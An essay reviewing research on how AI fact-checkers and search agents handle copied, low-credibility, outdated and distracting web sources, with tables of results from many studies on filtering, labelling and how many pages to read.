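In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. They broke each article's first 2,000 characters into overlapping five-word sequences and looked for articles from other outlets that shared most of them. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is higher, because they searched only a sample of the full collection and would have missed many copies outside it.

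Of the 150 matching pairs classified, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, 8 came from press releases, and 1 was an article that another site had republished. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices. Only some of this copying would be obvious to a reader, since newspapers with the same owner can have different names and designs.

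Matching text works well on ordinary reprints but fails when someone rewrites the article. The method found 92% of reprints that the team had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit and cutting the end. It found none of the 200 articles that a language model had paraphrased, and the result was the same with two other models. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce copies that this kind of check will miss.

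Metales and colleagues compared the names in articles instead. An independent report of an event usually mentions some people or places that an earlier report left out, while a rewrite adds few or none. This test separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, about as well as ordinary measures of text similarity did, but it identified only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one. Those articles often contain extra material, so they look independent even when the central claim has the same origin.

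The number of links in an AI answer can therefore be misleading. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed the service's own correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the pages cited for a central claim all traced back to the same original source. An ordinary citation check would pass these answers because the pages do support the claim. The figure covers only one service, and it doesn't mean the answers were wrong.

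The same team trained a small language model to write better-supported answers from a fixed set of search results. Out of 512 answers, the number that failed for having no valid citation or only one source fell from 228 to 24. Failures for a lack of independent sources rose from 123 to 172, probably because more answers passed the earlier checks and were then tested for independence. A model can add citations by rewriting its answer, but if all its search results trace back to one original source, it has to search again.

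Research papers need a different approach. A team that publishes five papers on its own method writes new text each time and may run new experiments, so comparing the text won't reveal much. Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, describe a checker for technical claims that looks at the people behind each paper. It considers three things:

- how many authors the papers share
- whether the authors work for the same institutions
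- how closely citations connect the papers

Each paper gets a High, Medium or Low rating for independence. This rating and a score for the paper's internal consistency determine how much the paper counts towards the consensus. Du and colleagues don't give the exact weights.

In one test, AutoVerifier checked a 2025 paper by the company Kipu Quantum, which reported that its algorithm ran faster on a quantum computer than competing methods did on ordinary ones. AutoVerifier found four supporting papers and two outside evaluations that tested the claim directly. Each supporting paper shared at least four authors with the original, and both outside evaluations contradicted the claim. A simple count would therefore have favoured the company four to two, even though none of the supporting papers was independent. One of the outside evaluations had no ties to the company and was rated High. The other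 came from D-Wave, a competitor, and was rated Medium because D-Wave had an interest in the result but others could repeat its test.

The Medium rating mixes independence with bias. D-Wave didn't copy anyone, and its commercial interest is a question of reliability. A checker that already lowers D-Wave's reliability for that interest would penalise it twice by using this rating. A source can also lack independence and still provide strong evidence. A later paper by Kipu researchers and an IBM scientist acknowledged that ordinary computers could match or beat the company's method. The paper's overlap with the original makes it weak support for the company's claim, but the admission is strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest.

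The test covers one claim, so it can't show how often AutoVerifier's ratings are right. The ratings would also be difficult to apply to ordinary web pages, many of which name no author and cite nothing.

### How language models count copies

A checker may give all the pages to a language model and rely on it to work out which ones are independent. In January 2026, Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition alone changes a model's answer. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model received two tables about the same fictional person, building or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they named a source above each table. They presented every pair in both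 orders.

Among the institutions that the models favoured, government sources generally came ahead of newspapers. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both above named people and social media users. The researchers then put a government table against a social media answer with extra support, presented in three ways:

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
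| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

In the first two versions, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. Repeating one user's table worked almost as well as adding a second user, though it provided no new evidence. When one table named both users, the models kept the government's answer, even though two people now supported the other one. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared and little to how many people supported it.

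The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not be swayed by simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

Extra training helped more. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had originally given without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source conflicted with a table that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The reduction was 78.3% when a government source conflicted with a social media user, although the training examples had included neither type of source. Nobody knows yet whether this training would work as well on larger models.

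The design limits how far these results apply to a working checker. The models had to pick one of two answers and couldn't reason in writing first. The facts were fictional, so background knowledge couldn't help, and the sources were tables instead of articles. Adding a "can't be answered" option to the test of source types changed the ranking little, and most models seldom chose that option.

Metales and colleagues used short news reports and two stronger models, along with two small ones. They invented people, made false claims about them and asked each model whether the claims were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

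| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates because they had only the reports to go on. Copies greatly changed the two small models' answers, but the note about the shared source hardly changed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim backed by three copies than one backed by a single report.

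However, Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note. Three copies of one story provide as much evidence as the story itself, so it should have accepted about as many claims as it did with a single report, which was 64%. Instead, it accepted none and called most of them false. When the researchers also allowed it to answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more sensible.

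The two studies differ on whether one source can sway a model by repeating itself. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, this repetition swayed all the models, including Llama 3.2 3B. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three copies to one outlet, Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the claims. The results may differ because the models chose between two values in the first study but judged a single claim in the second. In the second study, phi4 still accepted 62% of the claims repeated by one outlet, so it responded to repetition as well as to the number of outlets.

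Removing copies before the model reads them looks more dependable than asking it to ignore them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles, then showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. With copied reports, the share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from between 57% and 67% to 9%. The share was 14% when a language model had rewritten the copies, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2, so a small model loses some correct answers. The filter can't help when several outlets agree to publish the same false story and each writes its own version.

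## Keeping, down-weighting or discarding a source

After removing copies, a checker may still have one page from a hospital and four from unknown blogs. It could discard the blogs unread, rank them lower, or keep them and label them with their origin for the model. Discarding them is simplest, and *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which it looks attractive. Someone asks whether drinking water with meals dilutes the stomach's juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic says it causes no problems, while some lifestyle bloggers believe it hinders digestion. If the bloggers write better, a model may choose their answer, and discarding their pages before the model reads them prevents this.

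### The argument for discarding

The argument rests on three premises:

- Low-rated sources are wrong more often than highly rated ones.
- A model can't reliably tell from a page's text that the page is wrong.
- A checker loses little by dropping low-rated sources.

**Error rates.** Low-rated sources probably are wrong more often, if only because raters mark sites down for publishing errors. Measurements of how much more often are hard to find, especially for the pages that a search returns. Yao and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs and collected ten pages from Bing for each. Five language models scored the pages' web addresses for authority, without seeing the text, and then answered from the top-scoring pages. The table gives the share of correct answers:

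| Model | All ten pages | Three most relevant | Three with most authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 71.8% |

Keeping the three most relevant pages usually made the answers worse, so the gain from selecting pages by authority didn't come simply from reading fewer pages. But Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which weak pages are likely to mislead, and they mixed strong and weak pages. With all ten pages, the models did little better than a coin toss. On ordinary questions, where most pages agree, the gain would probably be smaller.

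Even if weak sources were wrong much more often than strong ones, that would only justify giving them less weight, not discarding them. On a yes-or-no claim, five independent sources that agree and are each right 60% of the time provide nearly as much evidence as one source that is right 90% of the time. A checker that discards all five loses that evidence. If the five are copies of one page, however, they count as only one source.

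Models are bad at spotting false claims from the text alone. In *Toward a Safer Web* (2025), an ordinary Llama model given only headlines recognised 53% of the false ones and 69% of the true ones. When the same model could look up evidence, it caught 99.8% of the false headlines. A result that good probably means the evidence covered the same stories, but it still shows that comparing pages, as a checker with several pages usually does, is much easier than judging one page alone.

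Newly written falsehoods seem to be harder for models to spot than old ones. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models rated the credibility of 490 false claims from fact-checkers' archives and 466 real news items, and scored the real items 2.1 to 2.4 points higher on average. For the two models that also rated newly generated falsehoods, the gap was 1.8 and 1.5 points smaller. The two collections differ in format and source, so novelty may not fully explain the result.

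The model's existing knowledge also matters. In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when shown a wrong figure from a named site, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, kept 53%. The premise is therefore weakest for well-known facts and newer models, and strongest for recent events that no model has learned about.

A model's difficulty with the text is also an argument for telling it about the source. The publisher's name may be more useful than the prose. When Yao and colleagues showed their models an extract from each site along with its address, the models usually ranked lists of sites less accurately. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation with the correct ranking fell from 0.74 to 0.63. (The correct ranking came from PageRank, so the test measured whether models recognise popular sites.)

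What a checker loses by using ratings to discard sources depends on how good the ratings are and how many sites have one. Media Bias/Fact Check rates only a small part of the web, and *WildSEEK* (2026), which uses its ratings to grade search results, describes them as limited to Western sources. A checker therefore needs a rule for unrated sites. Discarding them all would exclude most of the web, including many local and non-Western sources, but keeping them all might filter out almost nothing.

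A checker can sometimes discard a source without losing any information it needs. In the Pogba case, it could have dropped Mehr's page, because the BBC described both the false reports and the denial. If the search had returned only Mehr, dropping it would have led to "not enough evidence", a better verdict than "supported". But a low-rated site can carry the only accurate account, and Ge and colleagues warn that strict filtering may leave a model without the contrasting information it needs to recognise misinformation.

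### Three places where a rating can act

A checker can use the same rating at different stages. Before ranking, it can remove every document from a low-rated source. During ranking, it can move passages from better sources up the list. It can also put a description of the publisher next to each passage the model reads.

For ranking, Ge and colleagues use this formula:

score = relevance + β × credibility

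The number β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose an official page has a relevance of 0.4 and a credibility of 0.9, while a forum post has a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.2. If β is 0, the forum post ranks first. The two tie when

0.4 + 0.9β = 0.8 + 0.2β

which gives β = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Above that, the official page ranks first. Ge and colleagues set β to 0.8, so the official page would score 1.12 and the forum post 0.96.

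They also tried a stricter version that rounds credibility to 0 if it is below 0.3 and to 1 otherwise. The official page then scores 1.2 and the forum post 0.8. But if the forum's credibility were 0.35 instead of 0.2, both sources would receive the full bonus and the forum post would rank higher whatever the value of β. A small error in a rating near the threshold can therefore reverse the ranking.

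Adding credibility to relevance can rank a less useful page higher. With β at 0.8, an official page that is barely on the topic (relevance 0.1, credibility 0.9) scores 0.82, while a blog post that addresses the claim (relevance 0.6, credibility 0.2) scores 0.76. Multiplying the two numbers reverses this order, giving the official page 0.09 and the blog post 0.12. In the original example, multiplication still puts the official page ahead of the forum post, by 0.36 to 0.16.

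*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested the multiplying version on 120 health documents. This method raised the share of suitable documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%. The documents' metadata identified the weak sources in this test, but a checker on the open web has to identify them itself.

Re-ranking a passage can have the same effect as discarding it. If the model receives only the top five passages, one that drops from fifth to sixth is left out. To include a weak source and also indicate that it is weak, the system has to put a description next to the passage.

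### Comparing the three on conflicting pages

Ge and colleagues tested all three approaches on CONFACT, the dataset with the Pogba claim. To build it, they started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false. GPT-4 judged whether the Google results for each claim supported or refuted it, and found both kinds of page for 611 claims. Human annotators then checked the pages and confirmed a conflict for 287, so the full set of 611 includes many claims where people didn't see the conflict GPT-4 did.

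Three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered a yes-or-no question about each claim. They normally read the five passages that best matched the question, and ten did no better. Without any information about sources, the researchers tried four methods:

- **Direct answer.** The model reads all the passages and answers.
- **Majority vote.** The model answers from each passage separately, and the most common answer wins.
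- **Ignore misleading passages.** The instructions tell the model to look for wrong passages and disregard them.
- **Reason first.** The model explains its reasoning before it answers.

The researchers then added source information by filtering, re-ranking or describing the publisher. They combined the publisher descriptions with three of the methods above and with a two-stage method, in which the model assesses each passage separately and then weighs the assessments together.

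Each approach ran once with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings alone and once with AI-written background checks, based on Schlichtkrull's method, filling gaps in those ratings. The table gives macro-F1 scores on the 611 claims, with the score for the ratings alone before the slash and the score for the filled-in ratings after it. Macro-F1 weights performance on true claims and on false claims equally.

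| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.1 | 46.0 (probably a misprint) | 70.8 |
| Majority vote | 46.0 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Ignore misleading passages | 63.3 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| Reason first | 68.5 | 67.7 | 71.5 |
| Discard low-rated sources | 66.3 / 62.3 | 69.9 / 69.0 | 71.0 / 68.6 |
| Re-rank by credibility | 62.8 / 65.0 | 65.6 / 68.4 | 67.8 / 70.0 |
| Re-rank, credibility rounded to 0 or 1 | 63.6 / 65.5 | 64.6 / 69.0 | 67.7 / 69.7 |
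| Describe sources, direct answer | 68.0 / 69.3 | 70.5 / 70.2 | 73.1 / 73.5 |
| Describe sources, reason first | 68.3 / 65.8 | 67.8 / 68.7 | 73.9 / 71.9 |
| Describe sources, ignore misleading passages | 64.6 / 64.5 | 70.1 / 70.5 | 69.0 / 70.5 |
| Describe sources, two stages | 68.4 / 67.8 | 64.4 / 63.3 | 64.5 / 63.8 |

Ge and colleagues also report plain accuracy, but it is almost useless here because the right answer is "no" for 486 of the 611 claims. A program that always answers "no" would be right on 79.5% of them, and on 82.2% of the 287 conflicts that people confirmed. Few of the methods tested beat those figures. The same program gets a macro-F1 of only about 44 on the larger set, because it misses every true claim.

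Majority vote is the most accurate method for Llama on the larger set, at 79.9%, but that figure is misleading. Judging from the scores, Llama answered "yes" to only two of the 611 claims under this method, Qwen to three and Mistral to four. The models may have answered "no" by default when a passage didn't settle the question, in which case "no" would win nearly every vote.

A majority vote is still a useful baseline, because it needs no ratings and any method that uses them should beat it. This experiment is little help in estimating how often bad pages outvote good ones, since the votes were "no" almost regardless of the evidence. A fairer version would allow a passage to count for neither side.

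Filtering with expert ratings changed the number of correct answers by at most two for any model, on either set of claims, compared with a direct answer. Many sources had no rating, and some low-rated pages may not have reached the top five anyway. Using a model to fill in the missing ratings gave the filter more to remove, and the results got worse. Llama answered 26 fewer claims correctly on the larger set and 16 fewer on the smaller one. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a checker loses little by discarding sources, at least when a model supplies many of the ratings. In a separate test with three rating categories, the automatic rater classified only 70% of sources correctly.

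**Re-ranking** showed the opposite pattern, lowering macro-F1 for Llama and Mistral by about three points with expert ratings but only about one point with the filled-in ratings. This is possibly because unrated sites got no credibility bonus under the expert ratings, so even good ones ranked lower. Ge and colleagues also point out that the most credible source often doesn't have the most relevant passage.

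Describing sources worked best overall, but the gains were small. The researchers report that Llama's F1 score rose by 10 points on the larger set, but when only the source information changes, its largest gain is 3.2 points, for direct answers with the filled-in ratings. Llama's best score with source descriptions (69.3) is less than a point above its best score without them (68.5). Across the three models, changing only the source information, with expert ratings, had effects ranging from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.4. On the smaller set, the effects ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 4.5.

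The gains were most consistent when models answered directly. With expert descriptions, Llama got 11 more of the 611 claims right. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 with reasoning also rose, from 70.4 to 71.3, so the small gains weren't limited to open models.

Some of the remaining errors came from the information about the sources. One question was whether Britain's deficit had come down under the Conservatives. The right answer was yes, and the fact-checking organisation Full Fact had the data. But the automatic background check rated a conflicting website, Tax Research UK, as highly reliable, and the model gave that site's answer. In other cases, the model gave the answer supported by three low-credibility sources instead of the one from a single authoritative source, even though it had descriptions of all four.

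Ge and colleagues also gave 20 claims to four researchers, each of whom judged ten. The researchers were right 49.5% of the time with no background information, 50.3% with expert descriptions and 48.5% when the descriptions included AI-written ones. Ge and colleagues take the last result as a sign that AI-written descriptions mislead people. But each condition had no more than 40 judgements, so a single answer changes the score by at least 2.5 percentage points, and these differences are too small to be meaningful. The annotators who built the dataset also struggled to judge sources. They rated about 96% of mainstream news sources as neutral or better, although Media Bias/Fact Check considered about 30% of them unreliable.

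### Old pages and false pages

Labelling sources for the model predates CONFACT. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. The label started at the document's relevance, dropped one level for each set period that the document was out of date, and could never exceed the reliability of the source. For example, if a question needs information from the last two weeks, a highly relevant five-week-old article from a good source drops two levels, to low.

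Most models of the time made limited use of these labels, so the researchers trained models to use them. They gave GPT-3.5 a question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it explain how the documents and their labels led to that answer. They then trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on the explanations.

The team also tested discarding low-credibility documents, but compared ordinary models that discarded them with trained models that kept them. This mixes up the effect of discarding with the effect of training. Their full results allow a fairer comparison, between ordinary models that read everything, read everything with labels, or read only what remained after filtering:

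| Model | Outdated: no labels | Outdated: labels | Outdated: discard | Fake news: no labels | Fake news: labels | Fake news: discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9% | 67.3% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 40.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 67.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 31.5% | 22.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.7% | 64.2% | 79.1% | 22.9% | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.9% | 20.4% | 22.7% | 17.9% |

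Discarding sources was clearly better than labeling them for questions with outdated or irrelevant pages, but labels were better for questions with fake news. A page's date and topic are fairly easy to check, so a filter based on them removes mostly useless pages. If the question is about the present, an old page usually adds nothing to a new one.

In the fake-news test, the researchers rated the source of every fake article low and the source of every real one high, so discarding should have left only real articles. Yet the models scored 18–29% on four-option questions, about what they would get by guessing. The likely explanation is that a real article could also be labelled low if it was only loosely relevant, and the filter would then remove it along with the fakes. If so, a checker should keep relevance, age and source reliability separate until it decides what to do with a page.

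The trained models reached 44–61% on the same fake-news questions, so training them to use labels helped. On three other datasets, accurate labels raised the trained 7B Llama model's score by an average of 14.4 points, but these labels marked the documents that supported the answer, which comes close to revealing it. *ReliableRAG* (2026) includes a similar best case, in which every planted false document gets a credibility score of 1 and every Wikipedia page gets 10. Tests like these show how well a model could use perfect ratings, but ratings on the real web are often missing or wrong.

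### How newer models use source labels

The models in CONFACT and the 2024 experiments are now old. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested somewhat newer ones on 1,584 claims, including 400 from CONFACT. They labelled each source as high, medium, low or unknown, then swapped the high and low labels without changing the text or the sources' names, so any change in the model's output had to come from the labels.

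When the labels indicated lower trust, the models became less confident and more likely to request another search, and higher trust had the opposite effect. This held in 49 of 50 comparisons for confidence and 49 of 50 for search requests. But swapping the labels also changed 4–23% of confident verdicts for the Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1, a model trained specifically for fact-checking.

Su and colleagues count all these changes as errors, because they think the content of the evidence should decide the verdict and the labels should affect only confidence and further searching. That rule seems too strict. When two pages contradict each other, as Mehr and the BBC did, the sources' reliability is a good reason to prefer one verdict to the other. Withdrawing a verdict can also make sense when the only source turns out to be weak. In one example, two passages from the US immigration agency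 ICE supported a claim that it had removed thousands of gang members. When their labels changed from high to low, the model's verdict changed from "supported" to "not enough evidence", with a request for another search.

Most of the changes were of this cautious kind, but in the main test 13–40% of them were reversals between "supported" and "refuted". These are much harder to defend, because lower trust in the evidence for a claim is a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't prove the opposite. For one Qwen3 model, about three quarters of the reversals happened when the evidence included no low-rated source, so the swap lowered the ratings of all the high-rated sources together.

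Stating the rule in the instructions didn't help. The models changed their verdicts more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, and in one case the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all of the increase came from models following other advice in the same instructions, which was not to commit themselves when they had only low-trust evidence. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine whether models treat a labelled source with caution or discard it.

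Training can make a model depend too much on labels. After a short round of training, Qwen3 8B changed 15.0% of its confident verdicts when the labels changed, up from 10.5%. Every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was false, so the model may have learned to treat the label as a clue to the answer. Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, with the labels swapped in one copy. This reduced the problem in four of six tests for the 4B model but had no detectable effect on the 8B model. Both models are small, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

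Other 2026 experiments suggest that models use some kinds of information about sources more readily than others. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the date of the evidence more consistently than explicit information about its reliability. Asking a model to rate a site before using it helped somewhat in tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, but raised the correlation between the site's expert rating and the model's change of answer to only 0.09. Models also do not always follow the source they rate as more credible. When Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, in 38 of 195 comparisons the models chose the source they had not followed when answering questions.

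Current evidence favours discarding pages for reasons the checker can verify, such as being a copy or being too old for the question. If a low rating is the only problem, the checker should keep the page, describe its source and record how it used that description. Zhao and colleagues include this in their grading rules for search agents, which have to name the source they followed and give a good reason for it. In their example, a blog post about a drug conflicts with the approval letter from the US Food and Drug Administration. A good answer follows the letter because the agency makes the decision and the blogger wrote before it came out. Anyone can check both reasons, but there are no such reasons to check when the checker drops a page before reading it.

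## How many sources to read

A checker that keeps weak pages and labels them has more to read, so it needs a rule for when to stop. An extra page might settle the claim or lead the checker to the wrong verdict.

### A toy model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each page has a 30% chance of containing the decisive fact and a 5% chance of being misleading, regardless of what the other pages contain. The chance of finding the decisive fact in *n* pages is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and the chance of meeting at least one misleading page is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Reading ten pages instead of three raises the first chance from 66% to 97% and the second from 14% to 40%.

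Whether the seven extra pages are worth reading depends on what the checker does when it has both kinds of page in front of it. The last three columns show the share of correct verdicts if the misleading page never wins in that situation, wins half the time, or always wins:

| Pages read | Decisive fact found | Misleading page found | Correct, never misled | Correct, misled half the time | Correct, always misled |
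|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 83% | 74% | 66% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 97% | 78% | 59% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% | 99.9% | 68% | 36% |

A checker that is never misled gains from every page it reads. The best number of pages is about eight for a checker that is misled half the time and about six for one that is always misled.

The checker that is always misled gets 14% of claims wrong when it reads three pages and 40% wrong when it reads ten, even though the two settings look equally good. With three pages, it has no evidence for another 27% of claims, but it can at least return "not enough evidence" for those.

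Real search engines put the most promising pages first, so the tenth page is less likely to help than the first. Websites also copy one another, so ten pages give fewer than ten independent chances of finding the fact or being misled.

### Three kinds of noise

Pages that don't help can differ a lot in how much harm they do:

- **Irrelevant pages** are about something else, such as a Manchester tram timetable when the claim is about Paul Pogba.
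- **Distractors** are on the topic but no help, like the pages about President Macron's remarks.
- **False pages** give the wrong answer, such as one stating that Pogba quit the French team.

In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 study in which distractors made answers worse but random passages did not. To measure how distracting a passage is, they gave a model a single passage without the answer and told it to respond only if the passage contained the answer. The passage's score is the probability that the model responds anyway.

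The researchers next added a second passage to one that did contain the answer. Accuracy fell by about 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, when the second passage scored above 0.8, and by about 5 points at most when it scored below 0.2. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the seven models, still lost 6 points when the second passage was highly distracting.

Even an accurate passage can be a distractor. In one example, a passage stated that many people wrongly believe Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B, a small model, then answered with that film, although the other passage gave the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*. Fact-checkers' articles also often state a false claim in order to correct it, so a weak model could read one and repeat the rumour as fact.

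Among passages that didn't contain the answer, the ones search systems ranked highest were the most distracting. Reranking the results with a second model made the top ones even more distracting. Reading further down the list therefore adds pages that are less likely to help but also, on average, less likely to mislead.

Distractors can also lead a checker to give a verdict when it should give none. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker on 65 claims labelled "not enough information". The checker got 49 right when it searched a small collection of passages that often had nothing on the subject, but only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. In Wikipedia it nearly always found something on the subject, which led it to call many of the claims supported or refuted. The researchers didn't check whether some of those verdicts had good evidence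 behind them, so some of the labels may be wrong.

### What happens when models read more

Older experiments mostly favoured using fewer sources. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did worse when the information they needed was in the middle of a long input. Ge and colleagues tested two small models on CONFACT, with four ways of using source descriptions. Going from five passages to ten raised macro-F1 in three of the eight cases and lowered it in five, and most of the changes were under two points. All the passages came from the same ten search results, so the extra five may not have added any new sources.

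Length by itself is much less of a problem for newer models. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash by hiding two facts among thousands of unrelated sentences and asking a question that required both. Both models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length tested, up to a million characters.

Passages that compete with the right one are harder to handle. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the number and length of passages the same and changed only how closely they matched the question. The small model Phi-2 got 52.5% of answers exactly right when it saw only the passage with the answer, and 24.5% when it also saw 19 close competitors. Replacing 15 of the competitors with less related passages raised the score to 30.5%.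 Competition explains part of the loss, and the rest comes from the added length and the four remaining competitors. A second small model showed a similar pattern, but its gain in exact answers could have been due to chance.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gives a simple formula for how such competition could increase with the number of distractors. If the right passage beats any one distractor with probability *q*, it beats all *N* of them with probability *q*ᴺ, and accuracy falls towards chance as *N* grows. If *q* were 0.98, the right passage would win 82% of the time against ten distractors and 36% against fifty. In a small test with GPT-4o, accuracy fell as distractors were added, but there were only ten trials per condition.

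For questions that need several facts, reading more can still be worth it. Banerjee and colleagues took 50 questions whose answers required two to four facts from different news articles and gave three models between 4 and 200 passages. Each cell below shows the share of correct answers, followed by the share that were correct and also cited all the necessary lines:

| Passages | All facts retrieved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
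|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% / 34% | 42% / 26% | 38% / 26% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% / 26% | 48% / 22% | 44% / 14% |
| 25 | 44% | 64% / 22% | 62% / 18% | 46% / 18% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% / 20% | 70% / 16% | 64% / 20% |
| 100 | 64% | 76% / 22% | 68% / 12% | 62% / 18% |
| 200 | 90% | 76% / 22% | 74% / 12% | 66% / 20% |

Accuracy rose by 18 to 32 points when models went from 4 passages to 200, and most of the gain came by 50. Each passage was only 256 tokens, so 50 of them are closer to a dozen articles than to 50 web pages. The articles came from a fixed news collection with no planted falsehoods, so the test measures how well models resist distractors, not how well they resist false pages.

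As the models read more passages, their answers improved but their citations got worse, partly because of how the citations were scored. The scoring ignored facts that the search had missed, so the models had less to cite when they read fewer passages. With four passages, GPT-5 was scored as citing everything necessary on 34% of questions, although the search had found all the facts for only 14%. But the fully cited share for GPT-5 and Sonnet also fell between 10 and 50 passages, which left readers without some of the citations they would need to check the answers.

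On the full set of 2,255 questions, the top ten passages included at least one necessary fact 82% of the time, but every necessary fact only 19% of the time. A checker that stops at ten passages will often have only half the evidence it needs for a claim that compares two companies or two dates.

AI models need to read fewer documents when the search is better. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models did best with one or two documents when the search method was strong, but with a weaker keyword search they kept improving up to five. For search agents, the number of documents per search may matter little. In *SEEDS* (2026), an agent that read three documents per search answered 37.5% of questions correctly, and one that read ten answered 35.3%. When the researchers replaced 80% of the unhelpful documents with on-topic distractors,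 both scored about 37%.

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models research tasks, with up to 200 tool calls per task. Only 12–14% of errors came from failing to find evidence, while over 70% came from mistakes in working out an answer or in handling conflicts and gaps. These findings seem to contradict the title of the paper by Banerjee and colleagues, but the models in that paper got the results of a single search, while these agents could keep searching. The tasks also consisted mostly of calculations and judgements, and only one question in eight asked for a figure that a source states directly. Once an agent can search many times, more pages probably won't fix most of its errors.

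### Searching for the opposite of the claim

A checker can also widen its search by changing the query. The system in *Contradiction to Consensus* searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both a claim and its negation. It keeps the sentences closest in meaning to each version, merges the two sets and gives the best matches to a language model.

Biswas and Uzuner, who built it, tested it with five models on four datasets: biomedical claims (SciFact), health claims (PubHealth), political claims (LIAR) and the mixed claims of AVeriTeC. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five models:

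| Dataset | Google, claim only | Google, claim and negation | All three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 57.8% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| AVeriTeC | 40.4% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| PubHealth | 48.7% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| LIAR | 39.1% | 39.8% | 29.8% |

With Google, adding a second query with the claim negated helped in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.7 points. Biswas and Uzuner describe the typical gain as 2–10%, but that is relative to the starting score. The experiment compares one query with two, so a second query that just reworded the claim might also have helped.

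Merging the sources helped a lot on AVeriTeC and hardly at all on PubHealth, and on LIAR it lowered the score by ten points. Used alone, Wikipedia and PubMed reached only about 20–26% accuracy on LIAR, so merging them with Google mostly added noise. A medical database contains little about a politician's voting record, so a checker should choose sources that suit the claim before adding more.

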